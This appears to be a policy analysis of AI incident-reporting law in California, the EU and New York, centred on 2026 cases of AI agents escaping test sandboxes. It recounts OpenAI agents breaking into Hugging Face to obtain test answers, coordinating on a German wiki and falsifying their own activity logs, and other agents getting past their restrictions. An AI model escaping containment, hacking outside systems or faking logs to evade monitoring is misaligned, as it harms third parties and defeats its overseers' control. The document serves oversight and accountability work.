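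CalMatters reported that the panel wants the deadline for critical safety incidents cut from 15 days to 48 hours. The most specific public account of the wider list comes from Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and campaigns for strong AI rules. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, he writes that any loss of control would be reportable, whether or not anyone was hurt. That would remove the injury condition that has kept most known incidents outside SB 53. It is less clear whether the theft of weights would also become reportable without injury, since thieves can take weights without any loss of control over the model.

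A 48-hour deadline would be shorter than New York's 72-hour deadline and, for most kinds of incident, shorter than the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice. Companies could probably meet it if the report stayed as brief as SB 53's, but they would find it harder if the state also asked for a root cause.

Two other recommendations would affect how much the state learns. The panel would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. It would also require Cal OES to investigate and draw lessons after any emergency shutdown order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which republished an Anadolu news agency report. The state could issue such an order only in an emergency, so this duty would not guarantee an investigation of an ordinary near miss.

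None of this is law. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, when they returned to Sacramento. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to enact "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Wiblin notes that Becerra welcomed the report without mentioning its most contentious proposal, a cap on the computing power that companies may use to automate AI research. Incident reporting therefore has a better chance of becoming law than some of the other recommendations, though a promise of "full" reporting does not settle which events would count.

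Timing is a further obstacle, because a law that California passes in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. Wiblin describes two quicker routes. An urgency measure takes effect on signature but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends, but the governor must first call the session. He also expects companies to challenge some of the new rules in court, on grounds that include free speech and the reach of California law beyond the state. A free speech claim could affect reporting duties, because they compel companies to disclose information they might prefer to keep private.

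Tam's *United States*, an overview of the emerging American rules, lists incident reporting among the subjects of several bipartisan bills in Congress, none of which has become law. In December 2026 Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, saw signs that mandatory reporting to Congress might attract supermajorities in both chambers, which could override a presidential veto. He is less sure of this than of support for measures such as export controls.

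In Europe, criticism has focused on other weaknesses. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), criticizes the EU for not requiring an independent investigation after an incident. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, so the notice requirement was not the main problem in that case. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not add a duty to report near misses.

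### Voluntary disclosure

Companies can already report more than the law requires, and several did so in 2026. But as Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script*, companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts. According to GovAI, some of the investigations that followed, including the one into the Hugging Face break-in, identified concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open.

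Before 2026 there was little common practice to build on. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' policies, OpenAI described formal response plans with escalation thresholds, designated leads and on-call staff. A company can have such plans for handling incidents internally without reporting them to anyone outside. The institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. It quoted a passage about notifying governments from the company's Frontier Safety Framework, but that passage concerns the company's assessment of a model's capabilities, which can reach a dangerous level without an incident or be below that level when one occurs.

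OpenAI promised a disclosure standard in September 2026. A good one could define events more precisely than a statute and change faster. It would also have to work across companies, and Matias and Zhang wrote in October that no standards exist for AI incidents or for the analysis that should follow them. They argue that transparency will be unreliable without such standards, because two companies may describe the same failure differently. Even if California made reporting mandatory, a state agency that received 40 incompatible accounts of agents escaping their test environments might struggle to see what they had in common.

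### The case for keeping the threshold high

Defenders of narrow thresholds have good reason to worry about the volume of reports. Suppose that five companies each run 100,000 agent tasks a day, and that in one task out of 10,000 the agent does something outside its instructions, such as deleting a file or opening a website it should not. If each of these counted as a loss of control, Cal OES would receive 50 reports a day, or more than 18,000 a year, and would have to find the few important ones among them. The actual rate could be higher or lower, but a statute that covers "any loss of control" needs to set a minimum level of seriousness.

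SB 1047 would have required companies to report only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. This test reduces the number of reports but relies on the company to judge a risk that nobody can measure well. A better test might use facts that engineers can check: whether the weights left the company's systems, whether a model accessed a computer it had no permission to use, and whether it disabled or falsified its monitoring. This list would leave out some worrying behavior, but a company would find it hard to argue that an incident on the list need not be reported.

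Cal OES defends the present threshold by saying that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is a correct reading of the statute. It is also sensible policy for ordinary hacking, since the theft of a payroll file from an AI company reveals nothing about its models. But it doesn't address the reformers' main concern, which is cases in which the model itself does the hacking.

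The most serious objection is that reporting exposes companies to lawsuits. A company that reports a near miss creates a record that it knew of a danger, and if a similar failure later hurts someone, the victims' lawyers will want that record. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks in the same week that the state published its recommendations, according to CalMatters. Those attacks had victims, so they were not strictly near misses, and the lawsuit may be justified, but other companies could still conclude that they should write as little as possible. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act already gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome, with strong rules on conflicts of interest.

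Aviation reduces this fear with limited immunity. California could similarly bar the use of a prompt and honest near-miss report as evidence against the company that filed it, while leaving prosecutors free to find the same facts in other ways. The recommendations that CalMatters described include no such protection. A company might report an embarrassing failure mainly to gain this protection, but a wider reporting duty without any protection would require companies to disclose the information most useful to people suing them.

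Trade secrets raise a different problem for near misses than for accidents, because a report filed within 48 hours may describe a flaw that the company has not yet fixed. A database of such flaws across all the leading developers would be a valuable target for spies. Industry groups raised a similar worry about SB 53's summaries of internal risk. This risk is a stronger reason to limit access strictly and keep first reports short than to leave the state uninformed. Narayan suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would at least save each state from building its own system.

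Others accept the need for oversight but doubt this approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is an argument against fixed technical requirements, and it would count against some of what California's panel wants, such as state standards for every large developer. It counts much less against wider reporting, which is itself a form of transparency. Bailey's reasoning does support the objection that a detailed list of reportable events may soon be out of date.

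Matias and Zhang question whether reporting rules should focus on frontier developers. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that openly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The developer of an open model cannot see what happens on other people's machines, so even a perfect rule requiring frontier developers to report near misses would not catch such a case. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the whole chain of companies that deploy a model, and take account of how much autonomy the model has and which tools it can use.

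### Evidence that could settle the question

The dispute over volume is the easiest to resolve. Before enacting a wider definition, California could ask each large developer to apply a draft to its logs from the past year, and have an independent evaluator check a sample. If only a few dozen events met the definition, the worry about too many reports would mostly disappear, but if thousands did, legislators would know they had to narrow it. The "dozens" of incidents in the governor's press release include only events that became known, so they can't replace this test.

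Cal OES's first annual summary, due in 2027, will provide a second test. If it contains no incidents from a year in which several companies publicly admitted that their agents had broken into outside systems, the current list will have failed to capture the evidence that SB 53's supporters wanted. To show that the missing reports would have prevented harm, reformers would still need cases in which one company's report led another company or an agency to fix a weakness before anyone exploited it. The searches that followed OpenAI's disclosure are a promising start, but it would help to know how many led to a repair.

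Candor is harder to measure, but one method is to compare what a company first told the authorities with what outside investigators later found, for incidents before and after Bonta's lawsuit. If first accounts become shorter and vaguer after the lawsuit, lawmakers should give honest reports legal protection before widening the duty to report. New York's experience may also help, since companies there will have only three days to decide what to write down.

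## What companies reported when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organizations' computer systems or used them in ways the owners had not agreed to. The table gives the main dates for each case.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | What authorities heard | When the public learned | Who brought it to light |
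|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Late May for earlier escapes, 20 July for the attack | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July. OpenAI told the European Commission before going public, and reported to the AI Office on an unclear date | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's part in it | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agents and the German site DseWiki | 11 May–2 July | Some weeks before 5 September | Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported it to the AI Office | Early September | Outside researchers |
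| OpenAI's agents and RubyGems | May | Unclear | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September | 11 September | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic's models and three organizations | From April | Late July | Anthropic told the Commission before going public | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta's models and outside organizations | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By late August | Meta |

No company is publicly known to have reported any of these incidents to Cal OES under SB 53.

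### Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It contained the attack, told law enforcement and described it publicly on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then it knew that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack, but not whose model the agent ran on. Clement Delangue, the company's co-founder, later said the agent's sophistication had made them suspect a leading AI developer, according to the German broadcaster DW.

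On 21 July, OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face breach. It said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran them, and had compromised part of the systems behind Hugging Face's live service, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company was testing the models' hacking skills and had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking anything. OpenAI said the models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

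Sources differ on how many models took part. OpenAI identified GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, so the law firm Faegre Drinker counts two. KQED cites a Bloomberg report of three. OpenAI wrote that the models involved "included" the two it identified, which is compatible with Bloomberg's figure.

Many agents can run on one model at once, and there were far more agents than models. According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR, one of the outside investigators, found that about 1,200 agents came across a message board that some of them had set up, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. The agents also falsified parts of their own activity logs. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions. In July, it was unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to its customers or partners. By October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the attack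 had left other customers' models, datasets and software packages untouched.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hardwareluxx dates the start to 9 July, which may be when the agents began getting out of the test environment. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July, about a week after it ended, and says it went public "the very next day". Rahmoune (2026), in *Hack de Hugging Face*, criticized this delay in the French technology press soon after the announcement.

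The technical report made the delay look worse. According to the account of it in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. It therefore knew about the escapes some six weeks before the attack, but not that an escaped agent would break into another company. The date OpenAI "became aware" of the incident could reasonably be late May or 20 July, depending on what counts as the incident.

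Outside investigators have accounted for only part of the period between those dates. MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes a 38-page document that OpenAI prepared with the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser and the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research as third-party investigators. But OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local. That excludes late May, the RubyGems incident and all but the last week of the activity on DseWiki. The public account of what OpenAI's agents did in the spring therefore comes mostly from OpenAI and from researchers who worked without its cooperation.

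OpenAI told European officials about the Hugging Face attack. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents privately before the public heard, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If OpenAI first made the connection on 20 July, it must have briefed the Commission within about a day. That briefing may not have been a formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, and Herbosch and his co-author Hannes Bastians also write that the company disclosed it to the office. Given these two independent accounts, it is fairly safe to say that OpenAI filed a report, but neither its date nor its contents are public.

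In the United States, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them. The Record reported that Hugging Face's complaint to law enforcement was still open when OpenAI came forward. Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but it was unclear whether his company would withdraw the complaint.

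### The German wiki

The second OpenAI case involved far more agents but less obvious damage. From 11 May to 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, to store results, share links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit weaknesses in the site, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE.

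Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, reconstructed this from the site's pages. They counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages and attributed them to 3,103 agents. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* gives a higher total of more than 15,000 edits, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives roughly 18,000 posts. The researchers' figures are the most precise, though they depend on how the agents labeled themselves.

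The public learned of the wiki in early September, about two months after the last edits, when Reuters reported it and the researchers published their work. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Company officials had known about it for weeks but kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It is unclear how they found out. The Next Web writes that outside researchers discovered the agents' activity, rather than OpenAI's monitoring, so OpenAI may have learned of it from them.

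OpenAI's explanation, which Engadget printed in full, was that it had put the two events in different categories. It treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, and followed the usual procedure for one, because it had affected OpenAI's own security and that of other companies. It treated the wiki as a case of "misalignment", the industry's term for a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend. Until then, OpenAI had reported such cases in research publications, and it considered the wiki similar to examples it had already published. One of those may have been the case it disclosed on 20 July, when it said it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

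This explanation plausibly describes how the company was organized, since security and research teams often have separate procedures, but it does not explain the silence of the last few weeks. Once the Hugging Face attack was public, OpenAI had good reason to think people would want to know that thousands of its agents had coordinated on someone else's website. The company conceded this when it wrote that its practices needed to expand. It also said it was still notifying parties its models had affected "in less significant ways", so there are probably more affected organizations than the public knows.

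### RubyGems and the reports to Brussels

On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. They said the agents had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry "for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information", according to Euractiv's French version of its statement, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. It is unclear when OpenAI first knew about the activity.

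A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report. This is the clearest official confirmation that any of these cases went unreported under the AI Act.

It is less clear whether OpenAI reported the wiki. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report but declined to say when it had arrived. The Next Web and Swissinfo both took him to be talking about the wiki, which had been in the news all weekend. But Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the wiki, and it linked that statement to its own coverage of Regnier's remarks.

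Swissinfo quotes Regnier as saying that the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI and was examining it. He did not say which incident it concerned. He may have meant the Hugging Face report, in which case reporters who had asked about the wiki drew the wrong conclusion. Euractiv went through the three OpenAI incidents one at a time, so it is less likely to have mixed them up. However, the spokesperson it cited confirmed the point about RubyGems, and Euractiv mentioned the wiki only in passing. The Next Web called the filing the first serious incident report of the new enforcement era. That would be odd if the filing concerned an attack that OpenAI had briefed the Commission on in July, although the formal report could have followed later.

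The available evidence suggests that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not the RubyGems incident. Nobody outside the company and the Commission can be sure whether it reported the wiki incident. The Commission could settle the question by naming the incident and giving the date.

Regnier said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take. On 16 September, OpenAI published an internal framework for reporting misalignment, meant to speed up incident reporting, and disclosed further cases with it.

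### Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its past test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organizations' live systems. In all three, the company had meant to run the tests in a sealed environment, but a configuration mistake had left an internet connection open. It announced the results on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

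The tests dated back to April, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu, so the earliest case may have gone unnoticed for more than three months. The evidence was in Anthropic's records, but nobody had looked for it. As far as the published accounts show, the models had not hidden from monitoring, whereas OpenAI's agents had falsified logs. Anthropic's review is a useful example for other developers because any company that keeps records of its tests can do the same.

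Anthropic told the Commission before it went public. Officials confirmed this on 31 July. They said that both companies would send more information and that officials would see whether a more formal follow-up was necessary. It is unclear whether Anthropic's private notice was a formal report under the AI Act or an informal warning. The three organizations appear not to have detected the intrusions themselves, or at least not to have connected them with Anthropic.

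Less information is available about Meta. In late July, KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures. By 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) listed Meta with them as a company whose models had been involved in hacking incidents. Mission Local reported that Meta's systems had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' live systems and that Meta had publicized this itself. Mission Local gave no dates and did not name the organizations.

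All the accounts except one attribute the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's models alone. The exception, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents titled *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), could give the impression that models from all three companies attacked Hugging Face. The database labels the entry's summary as AI-generated.

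### Developers that have disclosed nothing

KQED noted in July that Chinese developers were among those that had disclosed no similar incidents, and warned that this did not mean none had occurred. KQED is a Californian broadcaster, so its remark is weak evidence about what companies have announced in Chinese. Even if a complete search found no announcement, it would show only that no company had spoken publicly.

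A developer might have had such an incident without the public hearing of it, perhaps because the developer itself does not know. Anthropic did not know about its three cases until it searched its records, and a developer that has not done such a search cannot be confident that it has had no incidents. The victim may also not know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face had recorded thousands of the attacker's actions but could not tell whose model it was until OpenAI came forward, so a victim might never find out if the developer stays silent.

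The developer might also have told the authorities but not the public. In China, the operator of the damaged network files the report, so the authorities could have a report that does not mention the developer.

Another possible explanation for a company's silence is that it had no incidents. Anthropic found three in about 141,000 runs. At the same rate, a developer that had run only 10,000 comparable tests would expect about 0.2 incidents, so it would most likely have none to disclose. The real rate would depend on how capable the models were, what the tests asked of them and how well the company had sealed its test environment, so Anthropic's figure is a weak guide to other companies' rates. Still, silence from a company that runs few hacking tests is much less suspicious than silence from one that runs hundreds of thousands.

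The same reasoning applies to European and American developers that have said nothing. The most informative thing any of them could publish is the number of runs it has reviewed and what it found. A company's silence is almost no evidence about whether it had incidents, but a statement that it had searched 100,000 runs and found none would be evidence.

### The Commission's requests for information

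Borak reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. This rules out Mondaq's date of 29 August for the first requests and fits the date of 24 August that other lawyers gave. Regnier confirmed the requests on 1 September.

Most of these 30 or more requests had nothing to do with hacking, although news coverage tended to connect them with the hacking incidents. According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets. The larger set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, and it asked about those summaries and about copyright. Only the other set, which asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and independent evaluation, bears on the incidents.

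In a formal request of this kind, the Commission must give the legal basis and purpose, list the information it wants, set a deadline, and warn that wrong, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the AI Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered, among other subjects, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In Dublin on 14 October, she said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". She named no company on either occasion.

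That same day, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. According to Euronews, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Next Web, which carried Constantin's article, said it had not independently verified this. The report is plausible because the subjects Euronews listed match those Virkkunen described, and the officials who spoke on 31 July had already raised the possibility of a formal follow-up.

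By mid-October, the Commission had only asked the two companies for information. Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had not found a breach of the AI Act or imposed a penalty. The Commission has not said whether it sent simple requests or used a formal decision, which is stricter. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers test incidents, which gives the companies some reason to contest any finding against them.

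### Investigations in the United States

American authorities have mostly acted after the fact and on their own initiative. Mission Local reported in September that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In the week of 16 November, he sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, CalMatters reported. The lawsuit came three months after Cal OES said the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

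Alabama also opened an official investigation, according to the OECD's entry. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, but "to little avail", according to Mission Local. Those records matter because the public evidence is weakest on what OpenAI's staff knew in May and what they did about it, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. Bonta's lawsuit may be the best chance of filling that gap, since a court can order a company to produce internal documents it would not choose to publish.

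## Loss of control that injures no one

In most of the 2026 break-ins, an AI agent left the environment its developer had built for it, entered someone else's computers and injured no one. Beyond the best-known cases, Fischer and Presta list Australia's Medicare statistics portal, which an OpenAI agent breached, and three companies whose systems Google's Gemini hacked during a test by an outside laboratory. They write that no breakout has clearly met the American standard for reporting, and that it is unclear whether EU rules required OpenAI to report its attack on Hugging Face.

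The outcome under each law depends on a few words in its definitions. The Hugging Face attack is the best test case because it is the incident the public knows most about.

### California's deception category

SB 53 covers unreleased models. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". A model can be a frontier model before its training is finished. OpenAI could not avoid a report by arguing that the model mainly responsible was for internal research.

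The harm conditions exclude the attack from three of the four categories, because nobody was hurt and nothing published about Hugging Face suggests damage close to $1 billion. The fourth category, deception, requires no victim. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined its conditions soon after the attack and found each uncertain.

An incident falls in this category only if a model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done this, since the agents got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have just used every available means of solving the task, and in July public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions. METR's investigation partly answered that question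 in August, when it found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs is a fairly plain example of deception that subverts monitoring. OpenAI could still argue that a model has no intention to deceive, but the statute's phrase "deceptive techniques" describes conduct, so a court might not have to decide what a model intended.

SB 53 excludes incidents during testing only in its deception category, and only when the deception occurs in "the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". "This behavior" means deceiving the developer to defeat its controls or monitoring. Some press accounts overstated the exclusion. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. OpenAI's test used a benchmark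 called ExploitGym to measure how well models could hack, and Arnold and Llerena knew of no sign that OpenAI had designed the test to produce an attack on a real company. The exclusion therefore probably does not apply.

The loss-of-control category has no exclusion for tests. If an agent escaped from an evaluation and switched off a hospital's ventilators, injuring a patient, its developer would have to report the incident whatever the evaluation was for.

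The exclusion could also produce an odd result. Suppose a developer tests whether its agents will falsify their logs. One agent does so, then breaks into another company while the false logs hide its activity. The developer designed the test to elicit the falsification, so it could claim the exclusion even though nobody planned the break-in. The state could answer that the agent left the context of the evaluation when it left the test environment, but SB 53 does not define that context.

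### Whether the attack showed a greater risk of catastrophe

Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining condition the hardest to satisfy. The deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". They point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious, and that an attack that causes limited monetary harm and no injuries is far less severe than a disaster with dozens of victims.

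There is a good argument on the other side. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists kinds of conduct that could lead to a disaster, including a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The agents did both. The attack did less damage than the definition requires, but the deception category does not require damage. About 700 agents took part, after escaping through a previously unknown flaw. A developer that saw this would find it hard to maintain that its estimate of the risk of a much worse attack had not risen.

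Whether the rise was material depends on how one measures it. Suppose a company had put the yearly chance that its models would carry out a billion-dollar attack at 1 in 10,000, and raised its estimate to 1 in 1,000 after the break-in. The risk is ten times as large but still small. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that is already "foreseeable and material", so a developer could reasonably argue that the resulting risk must be substantial in itself, however much it has grown. The state could reasonably argue that a 1-in-1,000 chance of a billion-dollar loss each year is substantial by the standards of any other industry.

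This condition also requires a company to know whether an incident shows greater danger before it reports. Arnold and Llerena argue that determining this often takes more information, and that the purpose of reporting is to produce that information.

### Cal OES's reading

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. This is the only publicly known official application of SB 53 to a loss of control. Mission Local's account of the hearing includes no explanation of which condition the attack failed to meet.

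Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings about the falsified logs, so his view presumably rested on less evidence of deception than now exists, though the agency may have known more in August than the public did. The agency later told Mission Local that SB 53 does not make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is true but doesn't address the logs.

His remark does not bind a court. Cal OES receives the reports, but only the Attorney General can sue a developer for failing to file one. If the Attorney General sued over the Hugging Face attack, a judge would have to decide what "materially increased" means. OpenAI would have a sympathetic defense, since the agency in charge had said publicly that no report was due.

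The other incidents are easier to classify. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google said Gemini had found information online and guessed credentials for systems it believed were within the scope of its test. Anthropic's models reached real companies because of a configuration mistake and do not appear to have hidden anything. Without deception of the developer, neither case fits any of California's categories. The result would be the same under the New York and Illinois laws that take effect at the beginning of 2027, because both define a critical safety incident as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena.

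### The EU's list of harms

Under the EU's AI Act, the Hugging Face attack counts as a serious incident only if it led to one of the harms in Article 3(49). It killed no one, and no published account suggests that it disrupted critical infrastructure, let alone irreversibly. The other two harms are harder to rule out.

The case for serious harm to property is weak. Under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, one factor is whether the owner can still use the damaged property for its intended purpose. Hugging Face could contain the intrusion and rebuild what the agents had touched, and the attack left other customers' models and datasets intact. The cost of the time Hugging Face's engineers spent on the cleanup is not obviously harm to property.

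EU data protection law offers a better route because it protects a fundamental right. The agents used stolen credentials, and a named employee's login is personal data. Someone would then have to show whose obligations the attack infringed. They could be OpenAI's, if the law treats it as responsible for data that its agents collected without permission, or Hugging Face's, if its security was inadequate, although being hacked does not prove that.

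The small scale of the intrusion is another obstacle. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* says the draft treats an infringement as reportable only if it interferes significantly and on a large scale with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The draft's examples include discriminatory recruitment software and biometric systems that often misidentify people from certain backgrounds. A few stolen logins fall well short of that threshold. The draft does not govern general-purpose models, though, so the argument remains open. The case for reporting would be much stronger if an agent had copied the medical records of 200,000 patients. Somebody would then almost certainly have broken data protection law, and the developer would have to report the incident even if no patient was harmed.

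### The Code's cyberattack category

For a company that signed the Code of Practice, the category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event best. It expressly includes cyberattacks, and an agent that breaks into a company's live systems has carried out a cyberattack. However, the Commission's questions and answers on the Code suggest that such a breach does not count as a serious incident if it causes none of the harms in the Act.

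Other statements from the Commission suggest a broader view. Fischer and Presta write that its guidelines count cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, though they note that these are not binding. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission can enforce the Act over a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market, and he included cyberattacks. He was defending the Act in general and did not say that every such attack requires a report under Article 55.

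OpenAI's filings don't resolve the question, since a cautious company may report an event that the law doesn't cover. Hennis (2026) makes this point about the German wiki in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and a dormant website full of agents' messages is far from serious harm to property. Hennis assumed that the filing the Commission confirmed was about the wiki, which is in doubt, but his analysis of the harm doesn't depend on whether OpenAI filed. He also notes that the Commission has not said under which provision it received the report.

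Some of the Code's other measures apply to events below the reporting threshold. Hennis lists three outside Commitment 9 that mention near misses. One calls for a developer to reassess its whole safety framework if a near miss suggests that its models' systemic risks are no longer acceptable, and another makes near misses a source for identifying new risks. A signatory whose agent escaped and did no damage would therefore still have to take the escape into account, and the AI Office might eventually learn of it from the revised documents. A non-signatory such as Meta has not accepted these measures or the cyberattack category, so it could use the Act's four harms alone to decide what to report.

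### Models that have not reached the market

Even if the harm qualifies, a developer might argue that the Act does not apply to a model still in testing. The Next Web set out this argument after the wiki incident. The duties in Article 55 apply to a model's provider, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. OpenAI never released the research model it held mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

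The Act's wording supports this argument. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a product is placed on the market. He said lawyers have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers against an unreleased model. Some of those powers, such as the Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market, make little sense before release. The New Indian Express reported that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, have warned that current rules "do not apply to the research, testing or development phase".

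The Commission rejects this. Regnier said the Act can be "enforced against any provider, starting from the testing phase". His position builds on the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training in which it acquires its general abilities from a huge amount of data. A provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout that lifecycle, and may have to notify the Commission before training ends if it can foresee that a model will pass 10^25 operations.

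The guidelines answer the argument only in part. They explain how long the duties last for a model that the Act covers, but they also quote the definition that excludes research models, without saying what becomes of a model that never goes on sale. Their broad idea of what counts as one model does more to help the Commission. Anything a provider develops from the same pre-training run, before or after release, is the same model in the European Commission's view. An unreleased model can therefore have one of four positions:

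- The developer has already released the model and is testing it again. The Act applies. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was probably in this position, because accounts of the attack distinguish it from the unreleased model.
- The developer built an unreleased version from the same pre-training run as a model on the market. On the Commission's reading this is the same model, and the Act applies.
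- The model comes from a new pre-training run and the developer releases it later. The guidelines carry the duties back to the start of that run, but the Act's exclusion for research appears to cover the months before release. A developer could claim that it had nothing to report until the day of the launch.
- The model comes from a new pre-training run and the developer never releases it. The Act's wording favors the developer here.

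OpenAI's research model is in either the second or the fourth position, depending on which pre-training run it came from. The AI Office can ask the company which run that was, but it may not need to, because Sol's participation might be enough by itself. The Code covers harm that a model's involvement led to, even indirectly, and the model need not have been the main cause.

The guidelines state that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but in practice they bind the Commission, because it says it will base its enforcement on them. A developer that follows the narrower reading risks a fine and years of litigation over a report that would have taken a few days to prepare. That probably explains why OpenAI and Anthropic have cooperated while the law remains uncertain.

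### Herbosch's argument about future incidents

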